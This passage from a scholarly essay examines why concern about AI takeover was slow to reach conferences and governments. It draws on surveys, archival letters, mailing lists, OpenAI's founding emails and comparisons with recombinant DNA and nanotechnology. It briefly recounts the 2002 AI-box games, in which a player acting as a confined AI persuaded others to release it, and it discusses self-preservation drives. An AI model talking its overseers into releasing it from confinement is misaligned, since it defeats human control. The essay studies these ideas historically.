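| Organiser's affiliation | University; company; AI-risk institute; other | Shows whether members of the network or outsiders proposed the session |
| Funder | Conference only; company; AI-risk donor; unknown | Dates the arrival of new money |
| Share | Sessions on the topic divided by all sessions of that type in that year | Allows for the growth of the conference |

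The share has to be calculated separately for each session type because conferences have added many workshops. One workshop on AI risk is 10% of the total in a year with ten workshops and 2% in a year with fifty. Coders should also record the ties each organiser had to the institutes before the session. Otherwise, organising a session on AI risk would itself make someone a member of the network, and the test couldn't disprove the epistemic community account.

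The first twenty or so sessions that treat loss of control as serious would be the most informative. The capability account would be supported if these sessions followed striking results and at least half of their organisers had never worked for an AI-risk institute, written with its staff or taken its money. Multiple streams theory would be supported if the sessions stayed rare after the deep-learning results of 2012 until researchers had a method to present and a new donor or organiser had arrived. The epistemic community account would be supported only if the same few people appeared at all three conferences before outsiders joined in. To test the no-delay account, coders would look for sessions before 2000 whose speakers gave reasons for doubting the danger.

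Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers and Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors cover part of this subject. Both start in 2020, after AAAI and NeurIPS had held their first workshops. Because they deal with papers and authors, they can't show who organised a session, who paid for it or whether it was in the main programme.

### What researchers think when someone asks

Surveys can pick up worries, like those of 1972, that would not show in session titles. But Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the arrival of human-level AI until 2005, so surveys are no help for the decades in between. The main surveys since then used different samples and questions.

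| Survey | People asked | Answers | Response rate | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Participants in specialist conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | Average 18% chance of an "extremely bad" effect on humanity |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
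| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | 10% | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom is now mainly of historical interest. Many of its respondents had attended conferences on human-level AI, and this group gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. The overall average of 18% therefore largely reflects the views of people who had already chosen the subject.

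AI Impacts avoided that problem by writing to everyone who had published at the chosen conferences. In 2016, when Scopus contained two documents on "AI safety", the typical respondent put the chance of something like extinction at 1 in 20. Programmes and publication counts for that year therefore understate how many researchers took the danger seriously. Lack of concern can't fully explain why there were so few sessions. A shortage of methods, money or willing organisers, which are factors that multiple streams theory emphasises, may also have contributed.

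One result in the series also fits poorly with the capability account. After ChatGPT appeared, respondents' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority had risen from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, before ChatGPT, and was about 70% in 2023. Machines also improved a good deal between 2016 and 2022, so this counts only against the idea that ChatGPT in particular changed researchers' minds. Respondents judged whether safety research deserved more priority than it had at the time, so a steady share while the field was growing could mean that they wanted ever more of it. AI Impacts published a further edition in September 2026, but governments had been acting for three years by then, so the earlier editions matter more for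 explaining the delay.

Low response rates weaken all these figures, because people who care about AI risk may be more likely to answer. The problem is worst in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, and the 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned amount to 85 people at most. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with only seven of them having answered, so comparing them with other researchers shows little.

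Field's survey is most useful for asking what researchers know. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek things such as its own survival because they help it reach the goal. Respondents who knew these terms least were also the least worried.

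Field infers that communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. But the causation could just as easily run the other way, since people who worry about a danger read about it. If researchers really are unfamiliar with these concepts, that is a problem for the no-delay account, because they can't have weighed and rejected an argument they have never encountered.

Respondents may be more familiar with the argument than their knowledge of its name suggests. Only 37% knew even a little about "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. At least 14% of respondents therefore accepted something close to the idea while hardly knowing its name. A future survey could measure how many researchers have met the argument itself by giving half its respondents the technical term and the other half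 a one-sentence description. If far more people recognised the description, familiarity with jargon would be a poor guide to whether the warnings had reached them.

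## What letters, papers and mailing-list archives show

Most of the people who led AI research in the 1960s are dead, so they cannot be surveyed. Only their papers can show whether they knew of the warnings, what they said about them in private and why they set them aside. A few also argued in print, most clearly in an exchange in *Science* in 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener first gave his warning in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. *Science*, the association's journal, printed the adapted text in May 1960. Part of his evidence was that checkers programs had learned to beat their programmers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known such program. He replied in *Science* on 16 September, using Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added.

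Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces Samuel's reply to the fear that such machines could act too fast for people to correct them. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". A machine may seem to have intentions, but they are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

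Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel but a poor one to Wiener, whose war-game machine has no will of its own and destroys the country by doing what its makers told it. Samuel nearly concedes the point in his remark about subsidiary intentions, because a programmer who supplies the goal and the rules can still be surprised by what follows from them, as Samuel presumably was when his program began to beat him. Wiener had also described and rejected the "nothing comes out" objection in his article, so Samuel repeated the objection more than he refuted Wiener's answer to it.

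Samuel's reply supports the no-delay account, but only modestly, because it comes from one man who had unusual reasons to respond. Wiener had used his kind of program as evidence, so Samuel would probably have read the article even if every other computer scientist had ignored it. He also worked for a company that sold computers to a nervous public. A reply like his might have a probability of 0.5 if the no-delay account is right and 0.2 if most researchers paid no attention, a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

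### Samuel's second opinion

Samuel later moved to Stanford, and the old computer files of the AI laboratory there survive on a public website, SAILDART. One file contains his letter of 4 March 1981 to P. R. Masani, the mathematician preparing Wiener's collected works, and several drafts of comments on a 1952 article by Wiener. Samuel (1981) told Masani how difficult he had found it to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. In the drafts he accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and gave the 1960 article as his example.

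Samuel had left IBM long before he wrote the drafts, and his opinion had not changed, so his 1960 reply was not just a company line. The drafts also bear on the capability account. Samuel wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain and that their components had become a million times smaller. He expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, and supposed that Wiener would have been even more afraid if he had foreseen this. Yet twenty-one years of hardware progress had not made Samuel worry, and in one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". A defender of the capability account could fairly answer that the computers of 1981 were fast but still could not do much that looked like thinking.

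The drafts quote enough of Wiener's 1952 article to show that he later changed his mind. In the article, Wiener wrote that the machine's dangers were "not those of an independent will" but of human stupidity in material form. Samuel called the article level-headed, and its argument is close to the one he made against Wiener in 1960.

### The argument over Weizenbaum's book

SAILDART also preserves an argument among AI researchers about what was dangerous in their work. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed when people treated it as a sympathetic companion. At a symposium in 1965, the year of Good's paper, he had predicted that computer people would one day publish a bulletin with a doomsday clock, as atomic scientists did. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* attacked much of the AI community.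 In a draft review of 17 March, McCarthy (1976) objected that Weizenbaum used computing as a supporting example for the claim that the scientific worldview was morally wrong. Researchers then exchanged replies over the early computer network that linked the laboratories.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) insisted that he saw no way to bound how intelligent a computer could in principle become. That is half of Good's argument, but Weizenbaum did not add that such a machine might take control. He thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs, and he worried about computers as therapists, governments using speech recognition to eavesdrop, and the automated battlefield.

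McCarthy answered Weizenbaum within two days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), proposing five questions for a public debate at MIT. They included whether a computer could ever understand humans and whether research could be "obscene", but none was about machines escaping control. In the same message he mentioned research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms. He noted that the biologists had worried only that something infectious would escape the laboratory. McCarthy therefore knew that other scientists had asked whether their own creation could escape, but he did not raise that question about AI.

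He said he disliked such questions because he believed that people in the technology assessment movement, which wanted new technologies examined for harm, were trying to gain the power to approve scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping them. A researcher with that fear has a motive to resist talk of danger whether or not the particular danger is real. Such a motive does not fit any of the four accounts well. The no-delay account is the closest, but under it people would have weighed the warning itself.

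McCarthy also wrote that when one of his own ideas had not won acceptance in ten years or so, he could usually find something wrong with it, or at least something grossly incomplete. He was not writing about Good, whose paper was then eleven years old, but a scientist who applied his rule to other people's ideas would treat their obscurity as a reason not to pursue them.

Two of his correspondents came closer to Wiener's worry. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, wrote from MIT's AI laboratory that computers had a much greater capacity than other machines for "independent and unanticipated action", and concluded that a human must be responsible for anything a machine does. The Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg went further in *Weizenbaum book* (1976), a message that contained his review. He argued that hard problems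 would need programs that grow beyond anything their programmers write in detail. He said people should treat such a program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", and not trust it merely because they thought they had designed it intelligently.

Lederberg's point contradicts Samuel's, so by 1976 not everyone accepted the argument that machines return only what people put in. Yet Lederberg was not alarmed. He recalled that researchers in the early 1950s had promised machine translation and master-level chess "within the visible future", and that these predictions had been wrong. He thought the wiser among them should have learned not to forecast where they had new tools but no insight into the task. This is a stated reason for discounting claims about powerful machines, which the no-delay account requires, but it also fits the capability account because it depends on how poorly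 machines had performed.

Lederberg may have encountered Wiener's warning directly. The National Library of Medicine holds a copy of U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in which Wiener said that machines could definitely get the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and blamed intellectual laziness. The copy has the same collection number as Lederberg's documents, so he apparently kept it. This does not show that he read it, but it is evidence of possible exposure that a citation count would miss.

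Newspaper readers heard little of the exchange. Lederberg wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that the *New York Times Book Review* had requested and accepted his review but, as far as he knew, had never printed it. By September a Stanford colleague, Bruce Buchanan, was gathering the reviews for a departmental memo. Weizenbaum (1976) told him that McCarthy seemed unwilling to revise his, and Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, suggested telling readers that the reviews had already been "widely discussed via the networks". A decade later McCarthy considered the matter closed, and in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) he referred Weizenbaum's readers to his 1976 review.

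Leading AI researchers argued about the dangers of AI for months, and in these messages none of them raised or dismissed a machine takeover. This is only weak evidence against the no-delay account, which predicts at least a passing dismissal, since Weizenbaum's book set the topics and takeover was not one of them. The silence also can't be explained by nobody in the field having thought of takeover, because many of the computer scientists in Michie's poll four years earlier had called the risk substantial.

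### Good's change of mind

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The documentary film-maker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter of his book *Our Final Invention* reprinted by the website io9, that Good had to supply a biography of himself when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society in 1998. Writing in the third person, Good quoted the paper's opening sentence, placed it in the Cold War, and said that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and added that "we are lemmings".

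Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it years later, after Good's death, when he asked Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton whether Good had ever talked about the intelligence explosion. She remembered that he had changed his mind, and found a copy among his papers. The New Statesman (2023) quotes the same words but probably took them from Barrat, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. Barrat is not always reliable on details. He gives Good's birth year as 1915, while the archivists at Virginia Tech give his birth date as December 1916. This matters less here because he is quoting a document, which a historian could check against the copy Good sent to the society.

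Good changed his mind because of competition between countries. He did not say that a new machine had alarmed him, although a computer had beaten the world chess champion the year before. The note therefore does not support the capability account, and it would support the epistemic community account only if someone could show that Good had been reading Vinge or his followers.

The note is more useful as a warning to historians. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, came to think that it would probably end in extinction, wrote this down, and sent it to a large professional society. For more than a decade, his assistant was probably the only person who knew. If that could happen to Good, less famous researchers could easily have had similar doubts that left no public trace.

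### The collections

Wiener's papers at MIT are the best place to look for reactions to the early warnings. SNAC's catalogue record, *Norbert Wiener papers*, gives their size as 24 cubic feet, in 71 boxes and one half box. AIP's *Norbert Wiener papers* lists letters to and from the mathematician John von Neumann and the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch, and traces the development of cybernetics through them. The finding aid, which *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021) copies, names Albert Einstein, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the robot-builder Grey Walter among the prominent correspondents. But its index is selective, so it might not include a young computer scientist who wrote to Wiener once about machines taking over.

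MIT files Wiener's correspondence by date, so a historian can go straight to the months after May 1960 and read what people sent him about his article. Some folders are online, including Wiener (1946), *Correspondence, 1946 May-September*. Another folder, from the summer of 1956, contains Masani (1956), *P. Masani of The Institute of Science to Wiener*. Masani asked Samuel for his comments 25 years later.

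Virginia Tech's *Irving J. Good Papers* describes fourteen boxes, mostly filled with 41 bound volumes of photocopied articles, reviews, interviews, lectures and letters that Good compiled himself. There is also some loose correspondence. Because Good chose what went into the volumes, they are better evidence of what he wrote than of how others answered him. The archivists' biographical note covers his codebreaking and his books on probability but doesn't mention the ultraintelligent machine. Someone searching catalogues for collections about AI risk would probably miss Good's papers, even though he introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion.

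Turing's papers are at King's College, Cambridge. Stanford has those of McCarthy and of Edward Feigenbaum, who built early expert systems, and Carnegie Mellon has those of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. It is unclear what these collections contain about the danger of machines, and the lack of famous quotations from them does not settle the question.

Two other collections cover later years. CHSTM's *Joseph Weizenbaum Personal Archives* describes correspondence, teaching materials and research files at MIT from the 1950s to the 1990s. Chan (2009), *Guide to the Nils John Nilsson papers SC0944*, lists 21 linear feet of material at Stanford from Nilsson, another leading AI researcher, including letters and conference papers from 1977 to 2009. Nilsson's files cover most of the period between the IJCAI sessions of 1973 and the founding of the first institutes, which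 has no expert surveys and few citations.

### The mailing lists

From the 1990s, the people most interested in superhuman machines argued by email, and much of what they wrote is still public. The Extropians list brought together enthusiasts for life extension and other radical technologies. Yudkowsky posted to it, and in the early 2000s he set up his own list, SL4, for people who already took superhuman intelligence for granted. The name refers to the top level of his scale of how shocking a future technology seems.

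Mailing-list archives record who answered whom, on what day and with what objection, so they are better than the same people's publications for tracing how an argument spread. For example, they could settle when the Singularity Institute stopped trying to speed up AI and turned to safety, which Burden and colleagues could not establish. To find out, a historian would read Yudkowsky's posts on the SL4 mailing list in order and note when he first argued that building AI quickly might be a mistake, and who had been disagreeing with him.

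The lists could also show whether a core of authors met Haas's criteria before universities and governments consulted any of them. One episode suggests that they lacked shared tests of validity, which is one of those criteria. In two private text conversations in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and each time persuaded the other player to let it out. The players announced the results on SL4 but had agreed not to reveal what he had said, so list members could not examine the reasoning.

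Subscribers chose to join, so the lists provide almost no evidence about AI researchers in general. The discussions do not seem to have grown out of Wiener's work, either. LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, has a post titled *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, whose author is struck by how much the 1960 article overlaps with the forum's own themes. If people who discussed AI risk every day could be surprised by Wiener, they had probably worked out the argument themselves or borrowed it from someone else.

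### OpenAI's founding emails

Lawsuits have made some more recent private papers public. Tech Emails, an online index of exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, includes messages that Sam Altman and Elon Musk exchanged in 2015 as they planned OpenAI. On 25 May Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If not, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked what Musk thought of "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the laboratory should build the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment" and treat safety as a first-class requirement, and Musk agreed to all of it.

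Neither man knew in 2015 what would happen in 2023, so hindsight can't have shaped these messages. But Altman could have been making a sales pitch, since he was writing to a rich man who was already known to fear AI and whose money he wanted.

Another difficulty is that each side published the emails that helped its case. OpenAI released some of them in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that they showed Musk demanding that the company raise billions of dollars a year. According to The Decoder, Musk's lawyers cited Altman's email of summer 2015 as evidence of a promise that OpenAI had broken. A historian should use the emails mainly for matters that the two sides were not disputing, and the reasons for worrying about AI in 2015 were partly undisputed.

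On that point, the emails support the capability account less than one might expect. In his first message, Altman named a competitor but no new AI system. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, the Google laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he thought its chance of success was rising every year. Both men cared about progress, but they also cared about who was making it, which the capability account does not address.

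On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the court papers warned Musk that giving powerful AI away might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post from the previous month. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same day that the post concerned a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, but wrote that in the meantime sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. The leaders of a new laboratory thus had a modern version of Good's argument within weeks of its publication, and adjusted their plans for it in private. The epistemic community account predicts this kind of evidence, although these decision-makers ran a company rather than a ministry.

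In June 2015 Altman mentioned a letter on regulation and suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way. In multiple streams theory, this was a would-be policy entrepreneur preparing a proposal for government and delaying it for his own reasons. If the letter asked for specific measures, the lack of a proposal cannot fully explain why no government acted in 2015. If it asked only for general caution, the policy stream contained no specific proposal, as the theory requires.

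### What people remember

Memoirs are easier to find than letters but are worse evidence, mainly because of hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was and how well they predicted it. Suppose a researcher in 2014 put the chance of governments taking up AI risk within ten years at 10%. Asked today, she may sincerely remember saying 40%. She may also remember the people who disagreed with her as more foolish than they were, because she now judges their reasons by the outcome.

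Recollections published in 2026 by a machine-learning researcher who has been arguing about AI risk since the early years of deep learning are useful but limited evidence. The researcher recalls that many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as philosophy and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as old school. In this account, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, all played down the danger, and Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should probably think about the problem, but that other problems were more pressing.

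If that is right, it is good evidence for the no-delay account in the years around 2015, because it shows that eminent researchers knew the argument and rejected it as premature. Ng's remark is on record, but the softer claims depend on memory. The researcher reports Bengio's view only as "something like" the words given, and suggests that people dismissed the argument because their methods had just begun to work and they did not want to hear that this might be bad. That may be true, but it is a guess about motives by someone who lost the argument at the time and has since seen much of the field come to agree.

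In the same recollections, the author corrects a small error. An earlier instalment had implied that Russell began to speak out after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, but he had already raised the subject at an IJCAI panel in 2013. The uncorrected version makes the book look more influential than it was, and would mislead anyone using it to assess Bostrom's role as a policy entrepreneur.

Memory can fail soon after an event. In April 1976, when Weizenbaum's book had only just come out, he told McCarthy that a colleague had let him quote an internal memo on condition of anonymity. McCarthy at once wrote to Edward Fredkin of MIT, whose memo it was. McCarthy recalled Fredkin saying that Weizenbaum had simply announced that he would quote it.

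Good's recollections need checking too. In a 1996 interview he said that reading about neural networks had moved him to write his famous paper. Barrat, who reports the interview, dates the idea of the intelligence explosion to Good's work on the subject for IBM in 1960 and his talks two years later. But in the paper itself Good traced the idea to a 1951 book review. The interview may well be accurate about why he wrote the paper, but not about where the idea came from.

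### What an empty search is worth

Suppose that a historian reads the papers of one laboratory director from the 1960s and finds nothing about machines escaping control. How much does this show? It depends on how likely she was to find a discussion if there had been one. People talked in corridors, threw letters away and gave archives only part of what they kept. Say that she would find a discussion 40% of the time when one took place. She would then come away empty-handed 60% of the time if the director had discussed the danger, and always if he had not. The likelihood ratio is

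$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{discussed})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{not discussed})} = \frac{1 - 0.4}{1} = 0.6$$

If she started with even odds that he had discussed the danger, the probability falls only from 50% to 37.5%, a change of about 2 decibels in Fairfield and Charman's units.

The effect on the rival accounts is smaller still, because none of them implies with certainty that a given director did or did not discuss the subject. If the probability of a discussion is 0.8 under the no-delay account and 0.3 under the capability account, the chance of finding nothing is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 under the first and 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88 under the second, a ratio of 0.77. If she does find a discussion, the ratio is 0.32 to 0.12, or about 2.7 in favour of the no-delay account. It would therefore take roughly four empty collections to offset one letter that discusses the subject.

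Searching more collections for discussions among the same people helps only if the searches fail for different reasons. Perhaps half of these discussions took place entirely in conversation and left no papers. If the historian has an 80% chance of finding any discussion that did leave papers, the chance that the first search finds a given discussion stays at 40%.

| Collections searched, all empty | Ratio if the searches are independent | Ratio if half the discussions left no paper |
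|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, six empty collections are strong evidence that nobody discussed the danger. In the last column, six are hardly better evidence than two, and sixty would be no better than six. Historians can find out which column applies by looking for letters about something people certainly did discuss, such as the 1970s cuts in AI funding. If a collection contains plenty of letters about funding and none about machines taking over, that is some evidence that takeover wasn't discussed. If it contains no letters about funding either, its owner probably did not keep that sort of letter.

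By 1964 the general fear of machines had reached the business press. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opened with the old notion that man-made devices might overwhelm and even destroy humanity. Laboratory directors who wrote nothing about this fear had therefore almost certainly heard of it in some form. Their silence doesn't show whether they had come across the arguments of Wiener and Good, so a search of the archives should look for those arguments.

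### Documents that would separate the accounts

A few documents could do more than any number of further counts, if they survive.

| Document | What would favour each account |
|---|---|
| Letters to Wiener about his *Science* article, from May 1960 | Several reasoned rejections from computer scientists favour no delay; letters only about jobs suggest that few readers took in the danger |
| Letters of McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Feigenbaum that mention Good's paper, 1965–75 | Stated objections favour no delay; worry without any idea of what to do favours multiple streams |
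| Replies to Michie's poll of 1972, if anyone added comments | "Not for fifty years" favours capability; "nothing to be done" favours multiple streams |
| Emails among members of the AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Detailed arguments against an intelligence explosion favour no delay; dismissal of the people who warned of it points to their lack of standing as experts, as Haas's theory would predict |
| Altman's letter on regulation, 2015, and any answer from officials | A workable proposal that no politician would adopt favours multiple streams; officials who saw no need for advice favour Löblová's version of Haas; officials who found the machines too weak to matter favour capability |

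The letters to Wiener are probably the easiest to check, since they are in a few dated folders in one library. The panel's emails are the most urgent to collect, before old accounts and hard drives disappear. Most of the panel's members are still alive and could be asked for them now.

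## Tests on cases the theories were not fitted to

The most informative letters and emails are still unread, so researchers can't yet decide between the accounts using the history of AI risk alone. Other cases can help, and they also guard against choosing definitions to fit an outcome that is already known. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared before AI safety papers multiplied, and a researcher might infer that a field needs a published list of problems before it can grow. That rule is bound to fit AI because it was drawn from the history of AI, but it can fail when applied unchanged to another technology.

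Kingdon based his theory on American health and transport policy, and Haas and his contributors based theirs on subjects such as ozone and arms control. None of them drew on genetic engineering or nanotechnology. In both fields, people who understood the technology warned that something able to copy itself might escape. American officials had rules for genetic engineering within a few years, but the warning about nanotechnology led to almost nothing.

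### Recombinant DNA

The alarm over recombinant DNA began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that the course's teacher, Robert Pollack, insisted she stop, because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg saw no real danger at first, but that winter he suspended the work after consulting Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976.

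Other scientists continued with DNA that did not come from viruses. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined pieces of bacterial DNA and got them to multiply inside bacteria. Boyer announced the result at a conference that June, and the attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy put Berg in charge of a panel, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments.

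The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, set up an advisory committee that October, according to a timeline by the National Academies. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar and recommended that most of the work resume with precautions. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for its own laboratories and everyone it funded. Its committee had debated three versions, and the NIH (1976) described the guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

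The response came three years after Boyer's announcement and five years after Pollack's objection. But Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that people were already arguing in the 1960s about what the new biology might do to humanity. Some leading American scientists had imagined cloning outstanding people and redesigning human heredity, and their ideas drew serious criticism after a 1962 symposium in London. If we count from 1962, the delay was about fourteen years. The guidelines still did not cover what the critics had feared, because the organisers of the 1975 meeting had excluded human genetic engineering and military uses.

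Scientists and officials dealt quickly with a narrower danger, from experiments that laboratories could already do. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) looked for signs that the meeting had prepared for any risk fifteen or more years away and found almost none. One organiser, David Baltimore, told her that participants had spent little time on dangers even five years off. Grace's failure to find a precedent for acting early is more credible because she was working for MIRI, which would have benefited from one.

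### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", hypothetical machines the size of a protein or smaller that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He also warned that such machines could copy themselves out of control and consume the Earth's resources, a scenario people came to call grey goo.

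Drexler quickly had an organisation, the Foresight Institute, whereas AI risk had nothing comparable until 2000. The institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* says it was founded at the same time as the book appeared, to secure the benefits of new technologies while avoiding careless or malicious misuse. The institute's first meeting, in October 1989, drew about 150 people, and MIT Technology Review reports that policy and social consequences were among the main subjects.

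He also had access to politicians. In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited him to testify at a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005) describes Gore as enthusiastic, but the testimony it quotes is about cleaner manufacturing, not runaway machines. Scientists meanwhile worked to separate their research from Drexler's forecasts, and one critic called his movement "nanoreligion". The engineer Mihail Roco set out to promote nanotechnology without the exaggerated claims, and in 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. By 2004 federal agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on it.

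Public alarm peaked in the same years. Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, warned of self-replicating machines in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of them. By then Drexler was trying to calm these fears. He and a colleague published a paper arguing that factories could build things with molecular precision without self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education, Drexler (2004) complained that the fears had hampered rational debate.

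No lasting field grew out of this. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found a few small non-profits working on the subject. The largest, the Foresight Institute, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. The government's initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but nobody was running a focused programme to develop the kind of manufacturing Drexler had in mind. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for reducing its risks.

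Experts had considered Drexler's ideas. The Royal Society reported that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work. The National Academy of Sciences, in a review requested by Congress, identified no specific errors in his calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what future factories would do. His supporters dispute that he got a fair hearing. According to the Foresight Institute, prominent scientists called molecular manufacturing impossible without supporting the claim.

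### Comparing the two

The table shows how both cases score on the theories' conditions. The scores are judgements made with knowledge of the outcome, so a coder who did not know the outcome might disagree with some of them.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | Self-replicating nanotechnology, 1986–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stream | Ready by 1974, when leading scientists called a halt | Partly ready: the public was alarmed, but politicians mostly heard about benefits |
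| Policy stream | Incomplete in 1974, ready by 1976 | Not ready: no technical agenda for reducing the danger |
| Politics stream | Ready: the main funder was willing to impose rules | Not ready: officials wanted to promote the technology |
| Policy entrepreneur | Yes, Berg and others | Yes, Drexler |
| Epistemic community | Largely: recognised experts with a common aim, who disagreed about the size of the risk | No: shared beliefs but little standing with other scientists |
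| Technical capability | Experiments worked by 1973 | No self-replicating machine existed |
| Result | National guidelines in 1976 | No lasting field or rules |

Both cases had a committed entrepreneur, so having one can't explain why the results differed. If anything, Drexler was the more persistent campaigner. This counts against explanations of AI risk that rest mainly on Bostrom, Musk or another individual. The nanotechnology case also counts against the idea that enough publicity will create a field, because a bestselling novelist and the national press had publicised the danger.

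Multiple streams theory predicts both cases correctly if analysts require a workable proposal and a willing gatekeeper. If they apply it loosely, counting any change of government as a window, any book as a problem and any advocate as an entrepreneur, it wrongly predicts action on grey goo by 2001 at the latest.

The recombinant DNA case fits poorly with Kingdon's view that remedies come before problems. Berg's panel called for a halt in 1974 because nobody had satisfactory rules, and scientists worked them out over the next two years. They also began to develop weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory. Some of the remedies were older, such as the physical barriers that laboratories used for dangerous germs, but the alarm came before most of the detailed work on remedies.

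Haas's theory fits both results, since Berg's colleagues had recognised expertise and Drexler's supporters did not. Grace notes that three of the five organisers of the 1975 meeting won Nobel Prizes, one that same year and the others later. But the experts did not agree on everything, and Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against the organisers' statement at the end of the meeting. The scientists also raised the alarm and asked for a committee themselves, rather than waiting for uncertain officials to seek them out. The theory therefore fits only if, as Haas allows, a community's own findings can create the demand for its advice.

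The capability account also fits both cases if capability means being able to produce the danger, or being very close to it. Pollack objected when Mertz's experiment was almost ready, and the vote to alert the Academy came at the conference where Boyer announced that the method worked. The account fits less well if any impressive advance counts as capability. In 1990 two researchers reported moving individual atoms, spelling out "IBM" with 35 of them. This striking step towards building with atoms made headlines, but it did not lead scientists to organise against runaway machines.

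The no-delay account describes nanotechnology best, because scientific bodies examined the claim and gave reasons for doubting it. With recombinant DNA, scientists acted on a warning, but Grace reports wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe. A slow response to AI risk therefore does not by itself show that people were careless.

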